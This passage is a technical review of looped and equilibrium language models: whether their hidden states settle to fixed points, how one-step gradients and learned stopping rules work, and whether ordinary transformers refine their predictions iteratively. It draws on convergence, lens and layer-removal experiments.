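In 2025 Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that starts from a random state, runs the same group of four blocks repeatedly, and injects the input at every pass. They observed that some tokens' states orbited or drifted steadily in one direction instead of settling.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether four looped models settle. They ran each model for 128 passes on 256 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and recorded the distance between each layer's state and its final value. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, in Parcae (a looped model designed for stability), and in a Llama model converted into a looped one. In Ouro, which was trained with four passes and has no input injection, the state kept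 drifting. The distance must reach zero at pass 128 in any model, so the evidence for settling is the rapid early drop.

They also classified the tokens of the whole GSM8K test set. Only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, or 0.14% when the prompt began with a long description of the assistant's personality. With that prompt, 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. For the converted Llama model, the share rounded to zero.

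The test was lenient, however. It counted a token as settled if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state. Two states can pass while pointing 18 degrees apart, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues caution that the exact percentages depend on thresholds they chose by eye, although unsettled tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

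Cosine similarity can also make growing states look as if they are converging. Suppose every pass adds (1, 0) to a state that starts at (0, 1). After 100 passes the state is (100, 1), and the next pass hardly changes its direction, although it moves the state as far as the first pass did. Blayney and colleagues saw this false convergence in randomly initialised models that normalise before each layer and have no input injection.

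In all these models the loop contains several blocks, and the fixed point is a property of the whole loop. Suppose the first block adds 4 to the state and the second halves it. The loop has a fixed point at 4, because (4 + 4)/2 = 4, but the state between the two blocks is 8. At this fixed point, each block gets the same input in every round, but neither returns its input unchanged. Blayney and colleagues proved more generally that once the loop reaches a fixed point, the state after each block repeats from round to round, and these states can all differ. They found such cycles in the trained models that settled.

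Lu and colleagues make their claim about a single self-attention block. In a settled loop, however, a block moves the state from one point of the cycle to the next, and the other blocks bring it back. Reading 2 can therefore hold for the loop without holding for any of its blocks.

Input injection appears to matter for settling. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised 12-layer models with several arrangements of normalisation. All of them were unstable without injection, and most settled with it, although models with Ouro's arrangement did not.

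For a more controlled test, they trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a number ρ sets how much of the old state each pass carries over. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. When the model ran for more than 16 passes with ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose. With ρ = 0.25, perplexity stayed steady. Settling thus prevented the extra passes from doing harm, but those passes did not improve the predictions. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether a stable end state helps or restricts reasoning. Tomihari and Karakida's Sudoku models were most accurate near the edge of stability, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that it restricts reasoning.

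### What a settled state saves

Even if extra passes add nothing, a looped model whose state settles can need less memory. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for every pass. If the states settle, the model can keep only the set from the last pass. In the September 2026 paper on looped models, Huang and colleagues used this to cut storage to a third in models of Huginn's design that ran for five passes.

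How well the shortcut works depends on how the model was trained. When training always used five passes and sent gradients through all of them, the model did not settle. Sharing the last keys and values raised its perplexity by 21%, and running it for 64 passes raised it by over 25%. When gradients went through only the last two passes, sharing raised perplexity by at most 3% and running 64 passes raised it by at most 2%. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with gradients through all passes, sharing lowered the GSM8K score from 50.6 to 21.2.

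Training with a varying number of passes also encourages settling, but it trains the model at depths it will not use. A model trained at one fixed depth therefore predicts better at that depth. Huang and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by learning which depths to train on. At 1.6 billion parameters, their model with a third of the storage matched the average benchmark score of the fixed-depth model with full storage. Settling thus reduced memory use at about the same accuracy. This fits the finding in *Revisiting Implicit Models* that a weight-tied network with a finite number of passes can match or outperform an equilibrium model.

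Huang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the settled state directly when the model first processes a prompt. The network started as a copy of the looped blocks and was trained on a quarter as much text as the original model. On long prompts, it made this processing up to 1.79 times as fast but lowered the average score by 1.0 to 4.5 points. So a network can learn to approximate the settled state directly, but this took separate training. An ordinary pass through the block does not do this, though reading 4 would require it to.

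### The dispute over one-step gradients

A settled state can also reduce the computation needed for training. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term of the series I + J + J² + … in the exact gradient, which means differentiating through the last pass alone. For the earlier block wz + x with w = 0.5 and x = 1, the exact derivative with respect to w is 4, and the one-step version gives 2. At w = 0.9, they are 100 and 10. In one dimension only the gradient's size is wrong, but in several dimensions the error can differ by direction, so the gradient may also point in the wrong direction.

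Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, used this approximation to train a network with 27 million parameters on about 1,000 puzzles. The model has two transformer modules. One updates its state several times while the other's stays constant, and then the other updates once. Each run repeats this sequence. After a run, the model receives feedback on its answer and continues from where it stopped, for up to 16 runs. The gradient covers only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this with the theory of deep equilibrium models, which assumes that the states have reached a fixed point.

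In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objected that the modules had not settled. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model made only four updates before the two that the gradient covers. They had supported the assumption that the modules settle with a plot of falling errors, but the plot came from a configuration with many more updates. Even there, the second module's error stayed well above zero.

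Jolicoeur-Martineau's alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model, does not need the assumption. Its single two-layer network updates a reasoning state six times and then an answer state once. It repeats this round three times per run, and the gradient goes through all seven updates of the last round. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, it solved 87.4%, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. With a one-step gradient, the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell to 56.5%.

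This large effect shows that the approximation hurts performance when the states are still changing. It does not show that equilibrium training itself fails, because the comparison does not include the exact equilibrium gradient. The 87.4% model also mixes information between cells with a fixed-size feedforward network instead of attention, and the version with self-attention scored 74.7%.

In other settings the approximation worsens results very little. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, compared gradients in a 60-million-parameter language model with an equilibrium component. Perplexity was 33.91 with the exact gradient and 34.05 with the one-step gradient, but the exact gradient used 4.8 times the memory and took 2.7 times as long per training step. The solver converged for 99.7% of tokens. For Sudoku, with little data and more sensitive dynamics, they instead used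 a gradient that covers several passes.

Keeping more terms of the series is a compromise. At a fixed point in one dimension, a gradient with b terms omits a fraction Jᵇ of the exact value. Four terms omit 6% when J = 0.5, but 66% when J = 0.9. Huang and colleagues found that a 400-million-parameter language model trained with gradients through at least the last four passes came within 1% of its perplexity with full gradients, provided that the number of passes varied during training.

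### Fixed points that encode wrong answers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model also shows why convergence is not enough for reading 5. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that once the model had solved a very hard Sudoku, further runs left the answer unchanged. But on puzzles with only one empty row or one empty cell, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed this failure and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

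On hard puzzles, the state sometimes settled at a fixed point that did not encode the solution. The average error over all puzzles fell smoothly from run to run, as one would expect from gradual refinement. But the error on an individual puzzle usually stayed flat and then dropped to zero within a few runs, or never dropped. Ren and Liu conclude that the model is closer to guessing than to reasoning. They raised its accuracy to 96.9% by using the easier training puzzles, varying the inputs, and combining several versions of the model.

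A looped model can settle at a wrong fixed point as well as a right one, so settling does not show that its answer is correct. This contradicts a common interpretation of convergence. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes fixed points in looped models as states that "signify the completion of the reasoning process".

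### Equilibrium Reasoners

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tried to train models whose stable states are correct and easy to reach. Their method runs the Tiny Recursive Model's network repeatedly, without the root-finder or implicit differentiation used in a deep equilibrium model. For Sudoku, one iteration applies two blocks 21 times, making 42 layer evaluations. Training provides feedback and updates the weights after every iteration, for at most 16 iterations, and the model learns when to stop.

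The method changes training by starting each attempt from a random state and adding a little noise to each update. At test time, the model can run for more iterations or try many random starts. The method then chooses among the results by majority vote, or picks the attempt with the smallest fixed-point error over its last three iterations.

They tested it on Sudoku-Extreme and on Maze-Unique, a set of 30 by 30 mazes that each have exactly one shortest path. They created Maze-Unique because most mazes in an earlier benchmark had several shortest paths but only one labelled answer, so training penalized correct solutions. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

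| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Network without repetition | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| With random starts in training | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| With random starts and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same model, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same model, 64 iterations from 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Most of the improvement on Sudoku came from repeating blocks and from the training schedule used with repetition, before the two new changes were added. A network with 42 different blocks solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones. Two blocks repeated 21 times solved 32.6% of new puzzles, with a twentieth of the parameters and the same number of layer evaluations. Six blocks repeated seven times solved 4.8%. Running the two-block network 16 times as long, with a weight update after each iteration, raised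 its score to 74.7%.

Reaching the final 99.8% takes about 344,000 layer evaluations per puzzle, with 64 iterations from each of 128 starts. Learned stopping can save much of the computation. On a sample of 2,048 puzzles, a single attempt solved 96.1% with up to 1,024 iterations, and 95.3% with learned stopping, which used 59 iterations on average.

The Sudoku results again come from a network without attention. A self-attention version started at 72.0%, rose to 74.7% with the training changes, and reached 95.9% with more computation at test time. The maze models use self-attention throughout, so the approach does not depend on an attention-free network.

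The fixed-point error and the error rate fell together as the number of iterations and starts grew, but this is weak evidence that reaching a stable state causes the gain, because extra computation might lower both separately. Choosing among attempts is a better test, since they all use the same amount of computation. When training included random starts and noise, picking the attempt with the smallest fixed-point error matched or beat a majority vote. For the unmodified Tiny Recursive Model, it could do worse than a vote, because some attempts had settled at wrong answers. A small fixed-point error is therefore a useful sign of a correct answer only after training has made most stable states correct.

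Training with random starts lowered the maze model's score on a measure of dependence on the starting state from 28.6 to 3.7 points, and its accuracy rose by 24 points. The Sudoku model's score was already low and fell from 3.6 to 0.1 points, while its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. We would expect this pattern if dependence on the start had been reducing the maze model's accuracy. But using 128 starts still improved the Sudoku result considerably, which would be impossible if every start led to the same answer, so the measure doesn't capture puzzles on which the start still matters.

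Huang, Geng and Kolter also state when a small error would guarantee a correct answer. Passes near the fixed point must contract by some factor L below 1, the fixed point itself must encode the right answer, and the right answer must lead its competitors by a positive margin γ. If G limits how fast that lead can change as the state moves, it is enough that

‖f(z; x) − z‖ < (1 − L) γ/G

The argument combines the earlier bound on the distance to a fixed point with a bound on the output. With L = 0.9, γ = 1 and G = 2, the error must be below 0.05. The experiments do not check these conditions for individual puzzles. Huang, Geng and Kolter use "attractor" for both exact fixed points and small cycles, so the stable states may be either.

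Later work suggests that extra iterations can help without the two training changes. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites experiments in which the Tiny Recursive Model solved more hard Sudokus when it ran for far more iterations than its training limit. This doesn't contradict the results above, but it means improvement with extra iterations is not by itself evidence for the new training method.

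### Using convergence to decide when to stop

If settling showed that a model had finished, the model would not need a learned stopping rule. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (June 2026) presents a looped transformer that uses settling as its stopping signal. According to *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), each update moves the state only a fraction of the way towards the block's output, the fraction shrinks over time, and the model stops when the relative error is small. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* also includes a proof that the state stays bounded.

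If an update covers only a thousandth of the distance from z to f(z; x), the state barely moves even when that distance, the fixed-point error, is large. When steps shrink, a stopping rule therefore has to measure the full error, not just the last movement. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) questions whether the states where the model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* stops are fixed points. Its own model keeps the state in a bounded convex region, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists.

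The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model might have the right answer well before its fixed-point error becomes small. For example, if the answer depends only on the first number in the state, an oscillation in the second keeps the error high without affecting the answer. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that *Fixed-Point Reasoners* alternates near solutions, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model spirals. It attributes part of the delay in convergence to these slow oscillations.

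### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad place the equilibrium at the end of an otherwise ordinary network. Their Attractor Model first runs a conventional transformer, the backbone, which produces a proposal y₀ for the output. A smaller transformer T then refines the proposal by solving

y* = T(y* + y₀)

The proposal is both the starting state and the injected input. It also has the same format as the final output, so the model can turn any intermediate state into next-word predictions. The solver uses Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states and their errors to choose the next state. It stops when the relative error is below a tolerance or after a maximum number of steps.

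They trained language models with 140, 370 and 770 million parameters on educational web text. The comparison models were standard transformers and Parcae models with the same number of parameters and the same training data. The largest models gave these results:

| Model | Parameters | Validation perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Core benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 770 million | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 |
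| Parcae | 770 million | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 |
| Attractor Model | 770 million | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 |
| Transformer, twice the training text | 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 |

LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts words that depend on a long passage, and the Core score combines a range of tasks. The Attractor Model beat both models of its own size on these measures at all three scales. It also needed 25% to 31% less training computation than Parcae, because the solver often stopped early. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say that their 770-million-parameter model outperforms the larger transformer. It did on LAMBADA and the Core score, but the larger transformer had slightly better validation perplexity and a better score on an extended set of tasks.

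At 60 million parameters, a deep equilibrium model reached a perplexity of 42.18 with an average of 14.6 solver steps, while the Attractor Model reached 34.05 with 8.4. Part of the difference came from using the same word vectors for input and output, which lowered the deep equilibrium model's perplexity to 38.74. When an Attractor Model started from zero instead of from the proposal, its perplexity was 43.87 and only 71% of tokens converged. When it started from the proposal but did not inject the proposal again at each step, perplexity rose to 51.92 and 12% of tokens converged.

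Surprisingly, the trained models hardly need the solver. They performed best after a single solver step, and predicting directly from the backbone's proposal worked nearly as well. At 140 million parameters, the proposal alone matched or beat Parcae with eight passes. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalisation. In their explanation, the solver acts as a teacher during training, and the backbone gradually learns to produce the state the solver would have found.

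Removing the solver after training makes so little difference that any advantage from the equilibrium must come mainly from training. But the proposal may be close to the fixed point for another reason. If the refinement module learned to return the proposal almost unchanged, the proposal would be nearly a fixed point from the start and the solver would finish at once. The backbone would then do nearly all the computation, and the gain over a standard transformer might come from the extra training path through the module. Training the same two modules with a fixed number of passes, one or two, would help distinguish this explanation from an effect of equilibrium.

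Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad made a more direct comparison on puzzles. They kept the Tiny Recursive Model's training procedure and its two states but replaced the fixed sequence of updates with a solver. There was no backbone, so each run started from the previous run's final state. Maze-Hard is the earlier maze benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with those on Maze-Unique.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
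|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

At 7 million parameters, solving for the equilibrium made the results much worse. At 27 million it gave better results, but the Tiny Recursive Model of that size scored zero on both tasks, which suggests that it failed to train and is a poor baseline. The best published version of that model, without attention, solved 87.4% of the Sudokus with 5 million parameters. The Attractor Model beat it by four points, with more than five times as many parameters. The two methods also compute their gradients differently, so even the comparison at equal size does not isolate the effect of reaching a fixed point.

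## Whether ordinary transformers refine towards a fixed point

Because an ordinary transformer has different weights in every block, there is no single map whose fixed point the hidden state could approach. A weaker claim is still possible: the state holds a running estimate of the answer, and successive blocks make smaller and smaller corrections to it. Researchers call this iterative inference. Skip connections make it plausible, because in models that normalise before each layer, as GPT-2 and most later language models do, a block can only add something to its input:

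zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + hᵢ(zᵢ)

Blocks with different weights could share a fixed point. If each block moves the state some fraction of the way towards the same target, a state already at the target stays there, even if the fraction differs between blocks.

### Two networks with identical states

Suppose the correct answer is 6 and the estimate starts at 0. In one network, each of four blocks halves the remaining gap, so the estimate goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. In another, the blocks add 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, whatever the current estimate is. (In a real model, these amounts would depend on the prompt.) The estimate takes the same values in both networks, but only the first has a fixed point at 6. Each block in the second would change any estimate, including 6, so it has no fixed point.

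No measurement on an undisturbed run can tell these networks apart. Interventions can:

| Intervention | Blocks that halve the gap | Blocks that add fixed amounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| Swap the first two blocks | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| Remove the second block | 5.25 | 4.125 |
| Run the second block twice | 5.81 | 7.125 |
| Third block's update after removing the second | 1.5 instead of 0.75 | 0.75, as before |

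If each block corrects the current error, later blocks partly compensate for a missing one, and repeating a block brings the estimate closer to the fixed point. Neither happens if each block adds its own contribution regardless of the error. Swapping two blocks makes no difference in either kind of network, so tolerance to swapping is poor evidence that a network refines towards a fixed point.

### Iterative inference in residual networks

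The idea comes from research on residual networks, image classifiers with skip connections. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave it a precise form. Let ℓ(z) be the loss if the final classifier were applied directly to the state z. For small updates,

ℓ(z_L) ≈ ℓ(zᵢ) + Σⱼ hⱼ(zⱼ)·∇ℓ(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the blocks from i onwards. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that point against the gradient, which makes the terms of the sum negative.

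On CIFAR-10, the cosine between update and gradient was negative in every block, most strongly in the later ones. In two of the four designs tested, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing them ruined accuracy. Most later blocks made small changes, and removing one had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mainly build new features and later blocks mainly refine them.

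The gradient test is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike the energies discussed earlier, ℓ depends on the correct label, which the network does not receive during the forward pass. The adding network would also pass the test, because each of its updates moves the estimate towards 6.

Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore also ran the last block of a 110-layer network for 20 extra steps, and the state grew explosively. After they scaled down the block's output, the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. Accuracy improved from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, whose classification a small change in probability could flip. There were only about 51 of these, so the gain amounts to roughly five of the 10,000 test images.

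They also trained networks in which the later blocks shared weights. These overfitted until each step had its own normalisation statistics and scales. The shared 110-layer network then had a test error of 6.62%, against 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for an unshared 110-layer network with three times as many. Later blocks can therefore come close to sharing one map if training requires it, but this doesn't show that they share one otherwise.

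### Reading a prediction from every block

To look for a running estimate in a language model, researchers use a lens, which turns an intermediate state into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens simply applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the state. It works fairly well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned matrix A and offset b for each block:

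TunedLens(z) = LogitLens(Az + b)

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" decodes a prediction from the hidden state after each block of a trained transformer. It first applies a learned matrix A and bias b to the hidden state, which are trained separately for each block to reproduce the model's final prediction. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the perplexity of these predictions tended to fall from block to block.

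Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 blocks. In every block, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude was far larger than chance would produce, but never exceeded 0.05. A gradient descent step would have a cosine of −1, whereas an update with a cosine of −0.05 points about 87 degrees away from steepest descent. The blocks reliably reduce the loss, but nearly all of each update goes in directions other than steepest descent.

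Predictions can improve during any computation done in steps, so their improvement does not show that the network is solving for a fixed point. To work out (2 + 3) × 4, for example, a network might first compute 5, which makes the answer easier to read from its state. It would then multiply that 5 by 4, rather than correct an earlier estimate of 20.

Training a separate lens for every block can also hide changes in how the state represents the prediction. If all blocks were correcting one estimate in a common format, a single lens should work throughout. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on one block usually worked on nearby blocks with a modest increase in loss, but the increase was larger when the statistics of the blocks' states differed more. This is evidence that nearby blocks share a format.

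Training can also produce readable predictions without any correction. The output matrix is applied to the sum of all the blocks' outputs, so training favours blocks that add something the matrix can use directly, even if no later block responds to it.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the early predictions are mostly frequent words, which later blocks replace with words that fit the context. They call this "Guess-then-Refine". However, frequent words are also the best prediction from a state with little information about the context, so the first guess may come from the lens rather than from an estimate the model uses. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the predictions converge between 61% and 90% of the way through the network, later for rare words than for common ones. Tuned lenses showed the same delay for rare words in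 all five Pythia models tested.

### Smaller updates without convergence

The prediction about update sizes has some support. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K. Relative to the length of the state, the updates were fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again in the last few blocks. Many updates before the drop pointed partly against the existing state, which suggests that they were erasing information, while those after it mostly reinforced the state.

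*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which later updates are smaller and align more closely with the state, and measures the size and alignment of updates in several model families. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models underuse their depth across different sizes, training methods and tasks.

Normalisation alone can make updates shrink relative to the state. A block normalises its input first, so the size of what it adds does not automatically grow with the state. If every block adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the state has length √n after n blocks. The next block turns it by 27 degrees when n is 4, but by only 7 degrees when n is 64. Yet the direction never settles, because quadrupling the number of blocks always turns the state by 60 degrees.

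Researchers call a stronger version of this effect the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) attributes it to exponential growth in the variance of the state, which pushes later blocks towards the identity map. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) gives a similar explanation in terms of the block's Jacobian. The identity map leaves every state unchanged, including wrong ones, so a small relative update in such a block is little evidence of whether the state encodes the answer. But this growth should shrink updates gradually, so it does not by itself explain the abrupt change in the middle of Llama or the larger updates at the end.

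Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each block of Pythia-410m turned the state. The first and last blocks turned it by close to 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, most of the blocks in between turned it by similar amounts, around 26 degrees, rather than by less and less, as they would if the state were settling towards a fixed point. Updates from neighbouring blocks also pointed in largely unrelated directions.

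Liu and colleagues suggest that many blocks make noisy versions of the same contribution, and that their errors partly cancel. If so, extra blocks help for the same reason that averaging more measurements does. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from models of different sizes and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth (the fitted exponent is 1.2 ± 0.3).

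Under the fitted formula, doubling the depth only about halves the error. Blocks that each removed a fixed fraction of the error would do much better. If each removed 10%, 20 blocks would leave 12% of the error and 40 would leave 1.5%. This comparison isn't decisive, because blocks in a deeper model might each remove a smaller fraction. Liu and colleagues also found in small trained networks that approximating a smooth process can produce the same inverse relation early in training.

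### Removing and swapping blocks

Language models tolerate the loss of most single blocks. When Belrose and colleagues removed each block of Pythia 6.9B in turn, only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted blocks and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, and deeper models were more robust.

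Lad and colleagues propose four stages to explain their results. The first blocks combine pieces of words, the next build features of the context, later ones assemble a prediction, and the last remove features that add noise to it. Some refinement happens within these stages, but blocks with such different functions would not share a fixed point. The change in the middle of Llama fits this account better than it fits a single smooth approach to an answer.

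Replacing a block with a copy of another is a stricter test of whether they compute the same thing than swapping the two. If one block adds 1 and the next adds 2, the total is 3 in either order, but replacing the second with a copy of the first gives 2. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares the two tests and finds that in Qwen3-8B, swapping two blocks could have little effect on the output even where replacing one with the other had a large effect. In Llama and Mistral models, both effects were small. Neighbouring blocks may therefore be close to copies of each other in some models, but a small effect from swapping them is not enough to show this.

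*SHARP* (2025) uses this partial similarity to compress models. It reuses one feedforward layer in place of its neighbours and adds a few parameters to recover the lost performance. Reuse works better in later layers than in earlier ones, and the method leaves the first and last layers unchanged.

In the most informative removal experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped one block of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much each later block's update changed. Later updates changed considerably when the skipped block was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second half, although blocks in both halves mattered about equally for the final prediction. The researchers recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so averaging is unlikely to have hidden a strong response.

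This is how the adding network behaves. The late blocks seem to make largely independent contributions to the prediction. If they were correcting a shared error, removing one would leave a larger error that the next blocks would have to respond to. The stronger dependence between blocks in the first half is compatible with correction, but also with blocks using intermediate results from earlier ones.

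Other experiments do show some correction. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites studies of self-repair, in which later blocks partly compensate for damage to earlier ones, as support for iterative inference. In an experiment described in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), states moved away from their usual path tended to return to it, most reliably when the disturbance was in the middle of the network. But a path that attracts nearby states is not a fixed point, because the state they return to changes from block to block. A model could correct some disturbances this way without repeating one calculation until the state settles.

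Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more depth, as an iterative solver might require. They measured how strongly each block influenced later computation, using 20 problems at each difficulty level of the MATH benchmark and 20 questions for each number of reasoning steps in a second dataset. Influence did not shift towards later blocks as problems became harder. In a separate test, they used linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Blocks at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more blocks rather than running the smaller model's procedure for longer.

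### Repeating blocks without retraining

Ordinary language models mostly fail the repetition test, which is the sharpest test in the toy example. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a group of middle blocks in frozen models. Six plain passes lowered the average score over 16 tasks by 17.7 points, to 37.9%. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports systematic damage from uncontrolled repetition, and attributes it to states unlike those that occur in normal use.

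Chen and colleagues did better with damped passes. They ran the group K times, moving the state only 1/K of the way towards the group's output on each pass. They interpret an ordinary pass as one large step along a continuous path, and the K smaller steps as a more accurate way of reaching the same endpoint. Their full method mixes the result with the output of an ordinary pass. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.6 points. Qwen3-30B provides a cleaner test because they fixed its setting before the evaluation. Its gains on eight benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 points.

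These gains do not imply that the blocks have a useful fixed point. If a group always adds 3 to its input, two plain passes add 6, but two half-steps add 3, the same as one plain pass. Small steps can therefore be harmless even when there is nothing to converge to. Chen and colleagues also tried methods that speed up convergence to a fixed point, including the Anderson acceleration used in Attractor Models. None reliably beat their simpler method, which led them to suggest that the middle of a pretrained transformer is "not contractive in any useful sense".

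If repeating a block makes a model worse, the state may still have settled, but somewhere that later blocks cannot use. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model trained with a fixed number of passes. Under extra passes, the direction of its state converged while the length grew, and the loss rose from 2.92 to 4.06. The consequence for the claim about ordinary transformers is the same whether the state fails to settle or settles somewhere unusable, because in both cases repeating the block does not lead to the answer.

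### Converting ordinary models into looped ones

Further training can teach pretrained blocks to work in a loop. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three models with about a billion parameters each into looped models. From the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, they kept the first four as an opening section, dropped the next six, looped the following eight as a group, and kept the last four as a closing section. A new linear layer fed the output of the opening section into every pass of the loop.

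After 120 billion tokens of training, a looped model built from pretrained Llama blocks still had a lower loss than one that started from random weights. McLeish and colleagues estimate that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. With the same amount of further training computation, converted models also did better on mathematics than the ordinary models they were built from. Pretrained blocks are therefore useful in a loop, but they needed retraining, and the loop in the converted TinyLlama still consisted of eight different blocks.

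*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a simpler conversion, which runs all the blocks of Qwen3-1.7B-Base three times. Without input injection, the second and third passes remained worse than the first even after training, by about 0.01 and 0.02 in loss. The successful version starts each later pass from a mixture of the original token embeddings e and the previous output z:

w e + (1 − w) z

With w starting at 0.97, the second and third passes ended about 0.02 better than the first. Because w changed slowly during training, every pass began mostly from the original input. The previous output may still matter more than its 3% weight suggests, because its vectors can be much longer than the embeddings.

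An improvement after conversion might come from the extra training rather than the loop. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, controlled for this by training each looped model alongside an identical model without a loop, on the same data and for the same number of steps. After a short fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, they compared average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems:

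| Qwen3.5 model | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 86.5% | 85.9% |

The smallest model improved, while the two larger ones did not change significantly. Part of the smallest model's gain came from finishing more answers before the length limit, but when a simple rule made both versions answer in time, the looped version still led by 57.3% to 54.8% with equal inference compute. Longer fine-tuning also failed to improve the 4-billion-parameter model on harder tests, where the 9-billion-parameter model scored up to 13 points higher, so easy benchmarks alone do not explain the larger models' results.

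These looped models were trained only briefly, and Sukthanker and Cameron note that successful conversions have used tens of billions of tokens. When they continued pretraining the 0.8-billion-parameter model for up to 5.2 billion tokens, the looped version overtook its twin in loss after about half a billion tokens, but it never overtook a twin trained with the same amount of compute. The blocks thus become better suited to repetition with more training, training they would hardly need if they were already correcting towards a shared fixed point.

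In *One Model, Two Paths*, Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) adapted pretrained models to run their middle blocks either once or repeatedly with the same weights. Training only the looped version made single-pass predictions worse. Training both together avoided most of this damage while keeping gains from the loop. We would expect less conflict between single-pass and looped use if one pass already moved the state towards the point that further passes approach.
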